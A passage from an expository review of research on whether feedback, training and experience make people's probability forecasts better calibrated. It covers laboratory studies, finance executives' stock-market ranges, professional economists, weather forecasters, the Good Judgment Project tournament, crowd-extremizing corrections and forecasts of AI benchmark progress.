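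Seeing the outcomes might also help more when people make the same mistake on every question, because a single correction then fixes all of their answers. Niu and Harvey reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that outcomes help when all the questions are about the same topic, such as causes of death in Sweden, but rarely help with unrelated general-knowledge questions.

*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives theoretical support for the idea that related questions differ from unrelated ones. It shows that people who don't see outcomes as they go along should expect to be well calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. If they think they may be wrong about all the events in the same way, they can learn something about the rest from each outcome. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggest that efforts to train people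 to be calibrated may be misplaced.

But seeing outcomes didn't help people correct their errors in Martin and Mandel's study, even though the questions were all about city populations. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's feedback did help, although their questions covered many topics. How closely the questions are related may matter only when people see outcomes without a summary of their record.

**The number of questions** probably isn't the explanation, as long as there are enough to reveal the error. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment, the ten rounds after the first produced almost no further improvement. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide for practitioners, compares calibration to physical fitness, which people build "through habit, feedback, and repetition". The experiments support feedback much more strongly than repetition.

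**The form of the feedback** matters. Summaries worked better than lists of outcomes for Benson and Önkal's football forecasters, but not for Du and colleagues' auditors. In Niu and Harvey's second experiment, people who received averages, such as "you overestimated by 0.52% on average", were 5 points more overconfident than people who saw individual outcomes. Niu and Harvey think the people who received averages overestimated how much the averages had helped them.

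A person also explained the results to Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants and to Stone and Opel's, but not to Martin and Mandel's. That may be why telling people how overconfident they were worked in some experiments and not in others. Or Martin and Mandel's participants may have had little overconfidence to correct. A study of intelligence analysts shows that comparing city populations doesn't reliably make people overconfident.

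### Lowering every answer

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course from Hubbard Decision Research. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a webinar by the same company as essentially a short version of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training.

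The course includes six quizzes with feedback and teaches techniques for checking confidence. In one technique, participants imagine choosing between two bets. The first pays $1,000 if their answer is right, and the second pays $1,000 if they win a wheel spin whose chance of winning equals their stated confidence. Participants who prefer the wheel are less sure than they said and should lower their stated confidence, while those who prefer to bet on their answer should raise it.

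Kelly and Mandel tested the analysts on city populations in two formats. When the analysts gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the true population, they started out overconfident and improved a lot. The average improvement was about as large as the standard deviation of individual improvements (*d* = 1.05). On true-or-false statements comparing two cities, they started out underconfident and became more so (*d* = 0.37). Analysts who improved more in one format didn't tend to improve more in the other. The study had no control group, but practice alone would not obviously produce this pattern. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident rather than better at judging how much they knew.

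A blanket reduction in confidence can look like a real improvement. Suppose someone says 80% on every question in a quiz, and gets 55% of the hard half right and 85% of the easy half. They are right 70% of the time overall, so they are overconfident by 10 points. After seeing this in a calibration table, they switch to 70% on every question and become perfectly calibrated on that mix. But they are still 15 points overconfident on the hard questions, and their underconfidence on the easy ones has grown from 5 points to 15.

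Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found signs of this in the people they had trained. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), they retested 15 of those people three months to a year later and compared them with 12 untrained people and eight experts who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. They ranked the 500 questions by difficulty, using the gap between the two populations, distances or dates in each question so that the ranking wouldn't depend on the participants' own answers.

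| Group | Correct answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Rise in confidence for each 10-point rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | 74% | +5.7 | 3.7 |
| Trained | 68% | 65% | −2.9 | 3.0 |
| Experts | 75% | 68% | −6.8 | 6.0 |

The trained group had the best calibration, so the effect of the training seems to have lasted for months, although Lichtenstein and Fischhoff hadn't assigned people to the groups at random. Trained people said they were 100% sure on 10% of questions and were right on 96% of those, while untrained people said they were 100% sure on 22% and were right on 85% of those.

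The last column shows how well people adjusted their confidence to difficulty, which training did not improve. Someone who adjusted fully would raise their confidence by 10 points whenever their accuracy rose by 10. Trained people raised theirs by only 3 points, no better than people without training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff acknowledged that the trained group might just have been lucky to get a test about as hard as their training quizzes. The experts adjusted better, but all eight were underconfident, apparently because they were determined to avoid overconfidence, which they had studied.

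Niu and Harvey found the same pattern with inflation. Feedback lowered overconfidence by about the same amount whether a country's inflation was easy or hard to forecast.

Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004), in *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, provide the best evidence that people can learn more than this. Their participants gave ranges for the future values of data series, which differed in how noisy they were and whether they had a trend. After feedback, they gave ranges for new series and could change the probability attached to each range. They started out overconfident and improved significantly. Bolger and Önkal-Atay found that they had mainly learned to judge how noisy each series was. Forecasters who can do this know which ranges to widen and which to keep narrow, so they don't have to make every range extremely wide to avoid overconfidence.

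Noise may be easier to learn about than the difficulty of a quiz question, because forecasters can see noise in the past data. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff remark that a quiz question's difficulty doesn't seem separate from the feeling of being unsure about the answer, so people have nothing else to check that feeling against. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Niu and Harvey's participants also had past data and didn't learn to tell which countries were harder to forecast.

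Lowering confidence on every question still counts as learning under the first section's test, but it doesn't help when the questions become easier or when the forecaster wasn't overconfident to begin with.

### From one kind of question to another

The training in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's original experiments carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Pauline and Joe Adams found in 1961 that practice on a series of tasks improved calibration on a different one, though by less than on the practiced tasks. In 1999, Brian Bornstein and Douglas Zickafoose found that training on general-knowledge questions made people less overconfident about their memory as eyewitnesses, but didn't improve their calibration more generally.

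Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested whether general training would help people in their own field. They asked 54 current and recent petroleum students at the University of Adelaide for ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right answer. After a first general-knowledge test, 25 of the students received a document explaining overconfidence and showing their own results. On a second general-knowledge test, the share of their ranges that contained the right answer rose from 42% to 59%, still far short of 80%.

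On petroleum engineering questions in the same format, the figure was about 50%, almost the same as for students who hadn't received the document. About half of the improvement carried over relative to the trained students' own first test, but none did relative to the untrained students. Babadimas and colleagues suggest that the students didn't recognize that a lesson from general knowledge applied to engineering too. The groups also had different backgrounds, since 72% of the untrained students had already taken a course that covered calibration, compared with 40% of the trained ones.

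Some training seems to carry over from practice questions to real forecasts. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the app's more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and accuracy. The study was exploratory, and the researchers estimated the effect by matching similar students. The Good Judgment Project also tested brief training in its forecasting tournaments.

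## Do professionals who forecast the same thing for years become calibrated?

Some professionals are well calibrated, but years of practice don't guarantee it. In the 1970s, American weather forecasters gave temperature ranges that contained the actual temperature about as often as the forecasters said they would. Finance executives who forecast the stock market year after year widened their ranges a little after each mistake, but the ranges were still far too narrow a decade later.

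### Executives and the stock market

Every quarter, Duke University asks American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs), to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They give a best guess, a low figure that they think the return has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If they are calibrated, the return falls between the low and high figures 80% of the time.

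Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analyzed more than 13,300 of these forecasts from 2001 to 2011 in *Managerial Miscalibration*. The return fell inside the range only 36% of the time, and the figure was 59% even in the calmest quarters. Usually only 5–8% of the executives invited to each survey responded, so those who did may not be typical, but the paper cites a study that found similar overconfidence among Japanese chief executives.

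*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2017 and followed individual executives through 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. The executives' forecasts and the actual returns both averaged 5.0%, so the executives weren't too optimistic, but they underestimated how much returns vary. Their ranges were 14.3 percentage points wide on average, while the middle 80% of annual returns since 1950 spanned 40.6 points. As a group they did worse over time, with the share of ranges that contained the actual return falling from 37% in the first ten years to 24% afterward.

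These hit rates are less certain than they would be with 14,800 independent forecasts, because executives surveyed at the same time were all forecasting the same return. The panel covers only about a dozen separate years of returns, and one crash can make everyone wrong at once. For example, none of the 280 executives surveyed in early 2008 gave a range that contained the next year's return.

Even so, the error is large enough for an executive to notice within a few years. Someone whose 80% ranges were calibrated would have only about a 3% chance of getting at most one hit in four independent years. At the executives' overall hit rate of 31.5%, they should expect about one hit in four. They could also have looked up past returns and seen how widely they varied, without waiting for feedback on their own forecasts.

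### After a miss

Boutros and colleagues compared 4,643 pairs of forecasts that the same person made a year apart, so the first had resolved by the time they made the second. Their main estimates allow for differences between individuals and for events that affected everyone in a given quarter.

Executives whose range had missed the return widened their next range by 2.0 points on average, from 12.3 to 14.3. To reach 40.6 points, they needed to widen it by 28.3. One correction therefore closed about 7% of the gap. (The paper's conclusion gives the correction as 7.5 points, but this is the difference between executives who missed and executives who hit.)

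The executives did seem to notice which side of their range the return had fallen on. When it was above their range, they widened the upper part of the next range by 38% and the lower part by only 13%. About half of all the executives who missed gave a wider range the next time. Those wider ranges contained the return 29% of the time, compared with 19% for executives who hadn't widened theirs.

When the outcome fell inside an executive's range, the executive narrowed the next range by about 5.6 points. This made their calibration worse, because most of their ranges were already too narrow. In *Managerial Recalibration*, an earlier draft of the study, Boutros, Graham and Harvey (2018) describe these hits as lucky forecasts that increase overconfidence. Ben-David and colleagues also cite a study of German stock market forecasters who became more overconfident after successful forecasts.

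The sizes of the two adjustments help explain why the ranges stayed narrow. An executive with calibrated 80% ranges has four hits for every miss. To keep the ranges at that width, they must widen four times as much after a miss as they narrow after a hit. These executives narrowed almost three times as much as they widened. About 72% of the first forecasts in the pairs missed, so the average change was roughly

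0.72 × 2.0 − 0.28 × 5.6 = −0.1 points

a year, which is practically no change.

However, some of the narrowing after a hit may just be executives returning to their usual width. An executive who happens to give an unusually wide range one year is more likely to hit, and will probably give a narrower one the next year whatever the market does. When Boutros and colleagues controlled for this, executives who had missed gave ranges only 1.2 points wider than those who had hit. The difference was still statistically significant, so executives do seem to learn from misses, but perhaps less than the main estimate implies.

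### One round of updating

Boutros and colleagues explain the small corrections with a model of an executive who learns by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an earlier belief with new evidence. In its simplest version, the executive knows the average return but is unsure of its variance (the square of the standard deviation). Suppose they hold their old belief as firmly as if it came from *n* years of returns. After one more year, their new belief is

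new variance = (*n* × old variance + squared error) / (*n* + 1)

where the error is the difference between the return and their forecast. A large *n* means strong conviction, so one surprising year changes little.

Take an executive who forecasts 5% with a range of 12.3 points, the average among those who missed. The range runs from about −1.2% to 11.2%. The researchers treat an 80% range as 2.65 standard deviations wide, which makes the executive's standard deviation 4.6 points and the variance 21.5. Now suppose the market returns −12.1%. The error is 17.1 points, which is the standard deviation of actual returns since 2000, and its square is 292. If *n* is 10, the new variance is

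(10 × 21.5 + 292) / 11 = 46

so the standard deviation rises to 6.8 points and the next range is 18.0 points wide. The table gives the result for other values of *n*, and for a year when the forecast is exactly right.

| Conviction in the old belief (*n*) | Next range if the return is −12.1% | Next range if the return is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 28.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 10 years | 18.0 points | 11.7 points |
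| 35 years | 14.3 points | 12.1 points |

The last row matches the 14.3 points that executives actually gave after a miss. They reacted as if their old belief rested on about 35 years of returns, although returns since 1960 had varied more than three times as much as the executives believed.

In this model, executives widen their next range whenever the error is more than one standard deviation. The range extends 1.3 standard deviations on each side of the forecast, so an executive whose range contains the outcome near its edge still widens the next one slightly.

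The model also predicts that updates shrink with experience, because *n* grows by one each year. The executives' updates did shrink, from about 3.0 points of widening after a miss on their first forecast to almost nothing after a miss on their ninth. The most overconfident executives also learned the least. Those whose first four ranges averaged less than 10 points widened their ranges by only 0.3 points after a later miss, while those who had started above 20 points widened theirs by 7.4. Boutros and colleagues argue that people who think returns vary little also tend to be very sure of it.

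Some of the evidence doesn't fit the formula. With *n* at 35, even a perfect forecast should narrow a range by only about 1%. Executives who hit had ranges of about 21 points on average, so they should have narrowed them by 0.3 points, but they narrowed them by 5.6. The order of hits and misses shouldn't matter either, because the formula adds up the squared errors. Yet executives who missed and then hit ended up with wider ranges than they started with, and those who hit and then missed ended up with narrower ones. Boutros and colleagues attribute this to conviction growing after the first year, but it could also happen because unusually wide or narrow ranges return to their normal width.

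The researchers inferred the executives' conviction from how narrow their ranges were, and they don't claim that executives literally use Bayes' rule. Executives might also make small corrections because they have forgotten last year's range or spend only a minute on the survey.

### The longest records

An executive who followed the model would eventually become calibrated. Even with *n* at 35, ten years of errors as large as the one in the example would widen the range from 12.3 points to 24.

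Four executives made more than 40 forecasts each. The one with the longest record, 44 forecasts, started with a range of 5 points. Over the next 17 forecasts, the running average of that executive's ranges rose to 13 points, and it was still about 13 at the end. The other three finished with even narrower ranges. Each of the four saw about ten years of outcomes, and they seem to have done any learning in the first half of that time.

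Another executive responded to every miss and still did not improve. In five surveys in 2012 and 2013, the market's return was above the top of this executive's range. Each time, they raised the bottom of the next range and left the top almost unchanged, so the range got narrower. They seem to have concluded that the market was doing well rather than that it was hard to predict.

### Economists

Forecasting the stock market is a small part of a CFO's job. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose participants forecast the economy for a living. They divide 100% probability among ranges of possible outcomes. In May 2024, for example, they gave an average probability of 40% that one measure of inflation would be between 2.5% and 2.9% that year.

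The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 forecasts from this survey since 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% sure, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Like the executives, they were much too sure of their forecasts but showed little optimism (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology*, 2024).

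Their overconfidence seems to depend on how far ahead they forecast. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's blog, divides the forecasters' squared errors by the variance they had expected, using forecasts of growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. The ratio is 1 if they judged their uncertainty correctly. For forecasts one to two years ahead it was between 2 and 4, so typical errors were 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters expected. For forecasts less than a year ahead it was below 1, so they were slightly underconfident. The same calculation for the executives, using the spread of actual returns, gives a ratio of almost 10.

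The long-range estimates are imprecise. For inflation, the data are consistent with a ratio of 1 at every horizon, and for growth, overconfidence is clear only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead. The results also depend on how the analyst converts a few probabilities into a variance. This, along with the different periods and the mix of short and long horizons, may explain why the hit rates look so much worse.

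Forecasters also differed in how sure they were. Some expected their growth forecasts to be off by less than one percentage point through most of the period, while others often expected to be off by more than two. The most confident forecasters tended to stay that way, although people's confidence did change over time. An outsider can recalibrate such forecasts afterward, and Han and Budescu used this survey to illustrate their method for doing so.

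### Weather forecasters

*Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) tested four forecasters at the National Weather Service's Denver office in 1972 and 1973. They had an average of 26 years' experience. Two of them gave ranges for the day's high and the night's low. Each first named a temperature that they thought the actual one was equally likely to be above or below. They then split the range below it into two equally likely parts, split the lower part again in the same way, and did the reverse for the range above. These five judgments produced a 50% range and a 75% range.

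Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the temperature 45.5% of the time and the 75% ranges 73.5% of the time. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The forecasters' ranges were also much narrower than ranges based on past temperatures for the time of year, so they didn't achieve this by making their ranges very wide.

For the other two forecasters, Murphy and Winkler instead fixed the width of the range at 5°F or 9°F and asked for the probability that it would contain the temperature. These forecasters gave probabilities that were considerably too high. They worked in the same office as the first two and had seen the same kind of daily outcomes, so experience alone didn't make them calibrated on every version of the task. But each group had only two people, so the difference might be due to the people rather than the methods.

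Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, found a similar contrast among 14 forecasters in St. Louis, who made 771 sets of rain forecasts in one winter. The forecasters were quite well calibrated on the chance of rain at a given point, which they forecast every day and which the Weather Service had been publishing nationwide since 1965. But when they were asked for the chance of rain at one or more of 20 gauges around the city, which is never lower than the chance at any single gauge and usually higher, their probabilities were much too low.

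In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from operational forecasts and experiments that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities. They suggested that frequent feedback was the reason, as Boutros and colleagues note.

These results show that the forecasters were calibrated, but not how they became so. The best evidence that feedback helped comes from an experiment in Zierikzee, in the Netherlands, summarized in *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1985). Allan Murphy and Harald Daan compared forecasts from two successive years. The forecasters appeared to benefit from feedback on their calibration, but by the second year they also had another year of experience.

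The Weather Service also checked its own forecasts routinely. *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary*, by Cooley, Zbar and colleagues, reports that temperature and rain forecasts gradually improved between 1973 and 1978, at local offices and at the national center. Better computer models may explain the improvement.

### Why the weather forecasters did better

Weather forecasters get more outcomes than executives, and get them sooner, but that can't be the whole explanation for the difference between them. A forecaster in Denver learned the next day whether a range had been right and faced a similar question on the next shift, while an executive waits a year for each outcome. Still, the executives' error was so large that a few years of outcomes should have been enough to reveal it.

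Executives may not have counted their hits and misses, and their small corrections look like reactions to the latest result. The Weather Service, by contrast, kept records and compared forecasts with outcomes as part of its work. In laboratory studies, too, summaries of people's performance often helped more than outcomes alone, although Niu and Harvey found that outcomes could help after only a few rounds.

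Weather forecasters also had a better starting point. By 1974, the Weather Service was routinely giving them probabilities from statistical models based on past weather. A forecaster who stayed close to well-calibrated guidance would be well calibrated without learning anything from their own record. Executives could have used the historical spread of returns in the same way, but only 3.5% of their ranges were as wide as that spread. They may have thought a range as wide as −12% to 28% was too vague to be worth giving.

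The events they forecast also differ. Financial markets can become much more volatile without warning, and the executives' hit rate was lower when volatility rose unexpectedly. Weather forecasters have similar trouble when they look further ahead. American seasonal forecasts in the mid-1990s were badly calibrated because those years were warmer and wetter than the 1961–90 baseline.

In the economists' survey, the same group was overconfident about growth two years ahead but not about growth a few months ahead, so differences between people or professions can't explain the gap. Short-range forecasts resolve sooner, which supports the feedback explanation. But they are also easier, since part of the year's data is already available, and forecasters disagree less about them.

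The two professions may also attract or promote different people. Ben-David and colleagues describe a theory that overconfident managers take large risks and either reach the top or get fired, while more cautious ones stay in middle ranks. If the theory is right, companies may keep replacing executives who have learned with others who haven't.

All of these comparisons between professions are observational, and people who forecast temperatures differ from those who forecast stock returns in their feedback, tools, incentives and training. The Duke researchers could test the effect of feedback more cleanly. Before the next forecast, they could show a random half of the returning executives how often their past ranges had contained the actual stock return, and see whether that half widened their ranges by more than two points.

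## Do forecasting tournaments improve from one season to the next?

Tournament forecasts can improve a lot, mostly because the organizers train forecasters, put them in teams, pick out the best and correct the crowd's average with a formula. In the best-studied tournament, forecasters in their third season were no better calibrated than those in their first.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, sponsored a tournament on world events. Forecasters answered questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Five university groups competed at first. After two seasons one of them, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

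The project recruited thousands of volunteers, most of them with postgraduate degrees. Each season lasted roughly nine months, and questions stayed open for a little over three months on average. Volunteers could revise a forecast as often as they liked until the question closed. The website showed leaderboards and recalculated volunteers' Brier scores whenever a question resolved. The project paid volunteers for taking part, whatever their accuracy.

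*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments in the first two seasons. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, and to receive training or not. The training took about 45 minutes and covered starting from how often similar events had happened, averaging several estimates, and watching for overconfidence. After each season, the top 2% became "superforecasters" and worked in elite teams the next year.

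This design gives good evidence about the effects of training and teamwork but not of feedback, because all the forecasters saw their scores. They also couldn't tell from those scores whether they were overconfident.

### More experience, same calibration

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analyzed 494,552 forecasts from the first three seasons, leaving out the superforecasters. They took the outcome each forecaster thought likeliest and compared its stated probability with how often it happened. Forecasters were 65.4% confident on average and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 2 points. (The paper's abstract puts it at 3%.)

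| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training halved the overconfidence of people working alone, and the effect lasted all season. More than half of that improvement came from lower confidence and the rest from better accuracy. The remaining overconfidence was worst at the top of the confidence scale. Forecasters said they were certain in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence.

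Forecasters with one, two and three seasons of experience had about the same calibration. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 2.0 points in the first month of the first season to 0.3 points in the last month of the third. But the last month's questions were much easier, with accuracy of 76% instead of 57%, so the smaller gap is weak evidence of learning. The paper reports that calibration improved between the start and end of a year, but later reports no evidence of improvement over either one year or three.

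Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that regular feedback helped, as it may have for weather forecasters. But they acknowledge that calibration was good from the start, and that it should have improved with experience if feedback had been essential.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) offers a fairer test because it compares newcomers with returning volunteers in the same season. The table gives both groups' average Brier scores, halved because the paper sums the errors for both outcomes.

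| Season and group | Newcomers | Returning volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Second, untrained | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Second, trained | 0.175 | 0.170 |
| Third, untrained | 0.165 | 0.180 |
| Third, trained | 0.160 | 0.165 |

Experience made no significant difference to scores, while training improved them by 6–12% in every season. The third-season comparison between newcomers and returning forecasters is less reliable, because the project took in volunteers from IARPA's other teams that year, and some of the "newcomers" may already have forecast for two seasons on those teams.

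Volunteers may also have made little use of their resolved questions. In the fourth season, when trained forecasters explained a forecast, they could tick boxes to show which principles from their training they had used. They ticked the principle of analyzing past forecasts after the outcome was known for only 88 of 6,714 explanations. Those explanations were associated with unusually bad scores, probably because people mostly look back after a forecast has gone wrong.

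### Updating, teamwork and selection

Chang and colleagues found that "targeted practice" was associated with better scores, but they measured it by the number of forecasts a person made per question. Someone who revises a forecast five times can use new information about the same event each time, and so could score better without having learned anything from earlier questions.

Mellers and colleagues' results for the second season clearly show the value of fresh news. These are average Brier scores, again halved, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

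| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Untrained people working alone improved by 0.10 between the first week and the last, several times the benefit of training. Unrevised forecasts also account for some of the overconfidence. When forecasters gave a probability of 100% soon after a question opened, they were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% near the end.

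Teams beat individuals in both seasons. Team members shared articles and criticized each other's reasoning, and those who commented more tended to be more accurate. Moore and colleagues found that teamwork mainly improved accuracy and training mainly reduced overconfidence.

The superforecasters started with a lead because they were selected for their high scores in their first season. If those scores had just been luck, they should have fallen back toward the average in the next season, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers 2015) reports that they did not in either of two consecutive years. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) also found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time among 743 participants. These results are compatible with Aldous's simulation, in which the winner was rarely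 the best forecaster, because a group of 60 top scorers can be much better than average even if luck decided their exact ranking.

It is harder to say whether superforecasters improved after their selection. They moved into elite teams and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The project didn't keep a random half of them out of the elite teams for comparison, so nobody can separate their original skill from the effects of better teammates and greater effort.

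### What training changed

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a statistical model to find which part of the forecasters' error each method reduced. They illustrate the three components with a game in which people forecast whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. Without further information, the right forecast is 25%.

- **Bias** shifts forecasts in one direction. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%.
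- **Information** makes forecasts vary with the outcome. Someone who has seen the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails.
- **Noise** makes forecasts vary for irrelevant reasons. Someone who has seen a toss from another game, and mistakes it for this one, also says 50% or 0%.

For real questions, the model imagines that everything relevant to an event adds up to a number *Z*\*, and the event happens if *Z*\* is above zero. The forecaster has an imperfect reading of that number, *Z*. Both follow normal distributions, and *Z*\* has a variance of 1. Then

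bias = mean of *Z* − mean of *Z*\*

information = covariance of *Z* and *Z*\*

noise = variance of *Z* − information

and the forecaster, unaware of any bias or noise, reports the probability Φ(*Z*/√(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The researchers estimated these quantities for two groups at a time and calculated how much each one contributed to the difference in their Brier scores. They used yes-or-no forecasts made 30 days before a question resolved, and defined "yes" as a change from the status quo.

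| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Trained teams against trained individuals | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

*Reduction in the comparison group's Brier score from each source.*

Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers meant it to remove biases. The main bias was a tendency to expect too much change. About 19% of the questions ended in a change. Untrained individuals had a bias of 0.46, which would lead someone who knew only that rate to estimate 33%. Trained individuals had a bias of 0.45, which gives practically the same estimate, while superforecasters had almost no bias of this kind.

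However, overconfidence counts as noise in the model, because random variation pushes forecasts too close to 0% and 100%. Less noise can therefore mean either that forecasters became more consistent or that they learned to avoid extreme probabilities. Moore and colleagues found that training lowered average confidence, which suggests that caution explains at least part of the reduction in noise, as in the laboratory experiments.

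Competition may have encouraged a different error. In the last ten days before a question resolved, superforecasters were slightly more biased than ordinary teams, because their forecasts of change had fallen too low. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were trying to come first. A strictly proper score like the Brier score rewards honesty only if forecasters care about the score itself rather than their rank. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% improves their Brier score by 0.0025 the 19 times in 20 that it doesn't happen and worsens it by 0.0875 the other time. This worsens their score on average, but a forecaster who does it on a few questions will usually climb the leaderboard.

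### Correcting the crowd

The Good Judgment Project could correct the average of its volunteers' forecasts, so it didn't need every volunteer to become calibrated. It usually had to move that average closer to 0% or 100%, even though individual volunteers were overconfident.

Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each finds a different, independent clue that justifies 70%. Both say 70%, so their average is 70%. But each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they raise the odds to (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84.5%. The average is too cautious because each forecaster has only one of the two clues.

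Random errors have a similar effect near the ends of the scale. If an event has a 97% chance, a forecaster can guess far too low, such as 70%, but can guess at most 3 points too high. These errors therefore pull the group's average toward the middle, even if some members are far too confident.

Organizers can estimate the correction from resolved questions without knowing who had which clue. The power formula from the first section, which raises the odds to a power γ, makes forecasts less extreme when γ is below 1 and more extreme when γ is above 1. Researchers call the second case *extremizing*. Imagine that a crowd's average was 70% on 200 past questions and 169 of them resolved yes. The crowd's odds were 2.33 to 1 and the actual odds were 169 to 31, or 5.45 to 1. Since 2.33² is about 5.45, the best γ is 2. On the next questions, the organizers would change the crowd's averages like this:

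| Crowd's average | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |

On questions like the 200 past ones, the correction lowers the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.131. In practice, organizers choose the γ that gives the best score across forecasts of all probabilities. The correction can also make forecasts worse. If everyone in the next crowd has read the same article, 70% may be exactly right, and raising it to 84% increases the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.231.

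Han and Budescu report that Mellers and colleagues applied this formula to more than 2,000 forecasters in the tournament and found that the best γ was generally above 1 but sometimes below it. Other researchers found that groups of experts need less extremizing than groups of non-experts. A more general formula also multiplies the odds by a constant, which can correct a shared bias. For example, if a crowd gives a 33% probability to changes that happen 19% of the time, the organizers can roughly halve its odds.

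Han and Budescu extended the power formula to forecasts that divide 100% among several ranges, such as inflation forecasts. If there are *C* ranges, the correction is

corrected *P* = [(*C* − 1)*P*]^γ / ([(*C* − 1)*P*]^γ + (*C* − 1)(1 − *P*)^γ).

With two ranges, this is the same as the original formula. With more, it moves probabilities toward or away from 1/*C*, the probability of each range if all are equally likely. In their application, *P* is the cumulative probability, the chance that the outcome falls in a given range or any lower one.

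In one of Han and Budescu's examples, from a 2001 European Central Bank survey, an economist assigned probabilities of 15%, 50%, 30% and 5% to four of nine inflation ranges. Inflation fell in the third of the four. The best γ for this forecast was 0.62, which changed the probabilities to about 13%, 27%, 34% and 26% and reduced the error score by 45%. Han and Budescu chose that γ after the outcome was known, so the example shows the most that a correction could help. For a real forecast, the user has to take γ from earlier rounds and rely on the errors repeating.

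Such a correction can work only if the errors are in the same direction. Forecasts of AI progress show how uncertain that can be.

### Repeated forecasts of AI progress

In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned skilled forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on several benchmarks as of June each year from 2022 to 2025. The two main benchmarks were MATH, a set of math competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams.

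In the first round, the forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% on MATH, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the second MATH result, 69.6%, was inside the forecasters' predicted range. But on MMLU their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, and the result of 86.4% was again far above their range.

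The forecasters had raised their MMLU forecast by 15.5 points, but most of that increase reflected progress that had already happened. In the first round they had expected a gain of 13 points over the year, and the actual gain was 24. For the second year they expected a further gain of only about 4.5 points, and it was 18. Steinhardt had warned publicly that their forecast looked too low, since combining two existing methods should already give about 74%.

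The platform may explain some of this. One participant recalled that it limited how wide a range people could give in the first year, and wondered whether some second-year forecasts were old ones that nobody had updated. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd did much better in the second round, with both results well inside their ranges. They had also seen the first round's failure, but two questions are too few to show that they learned from it.

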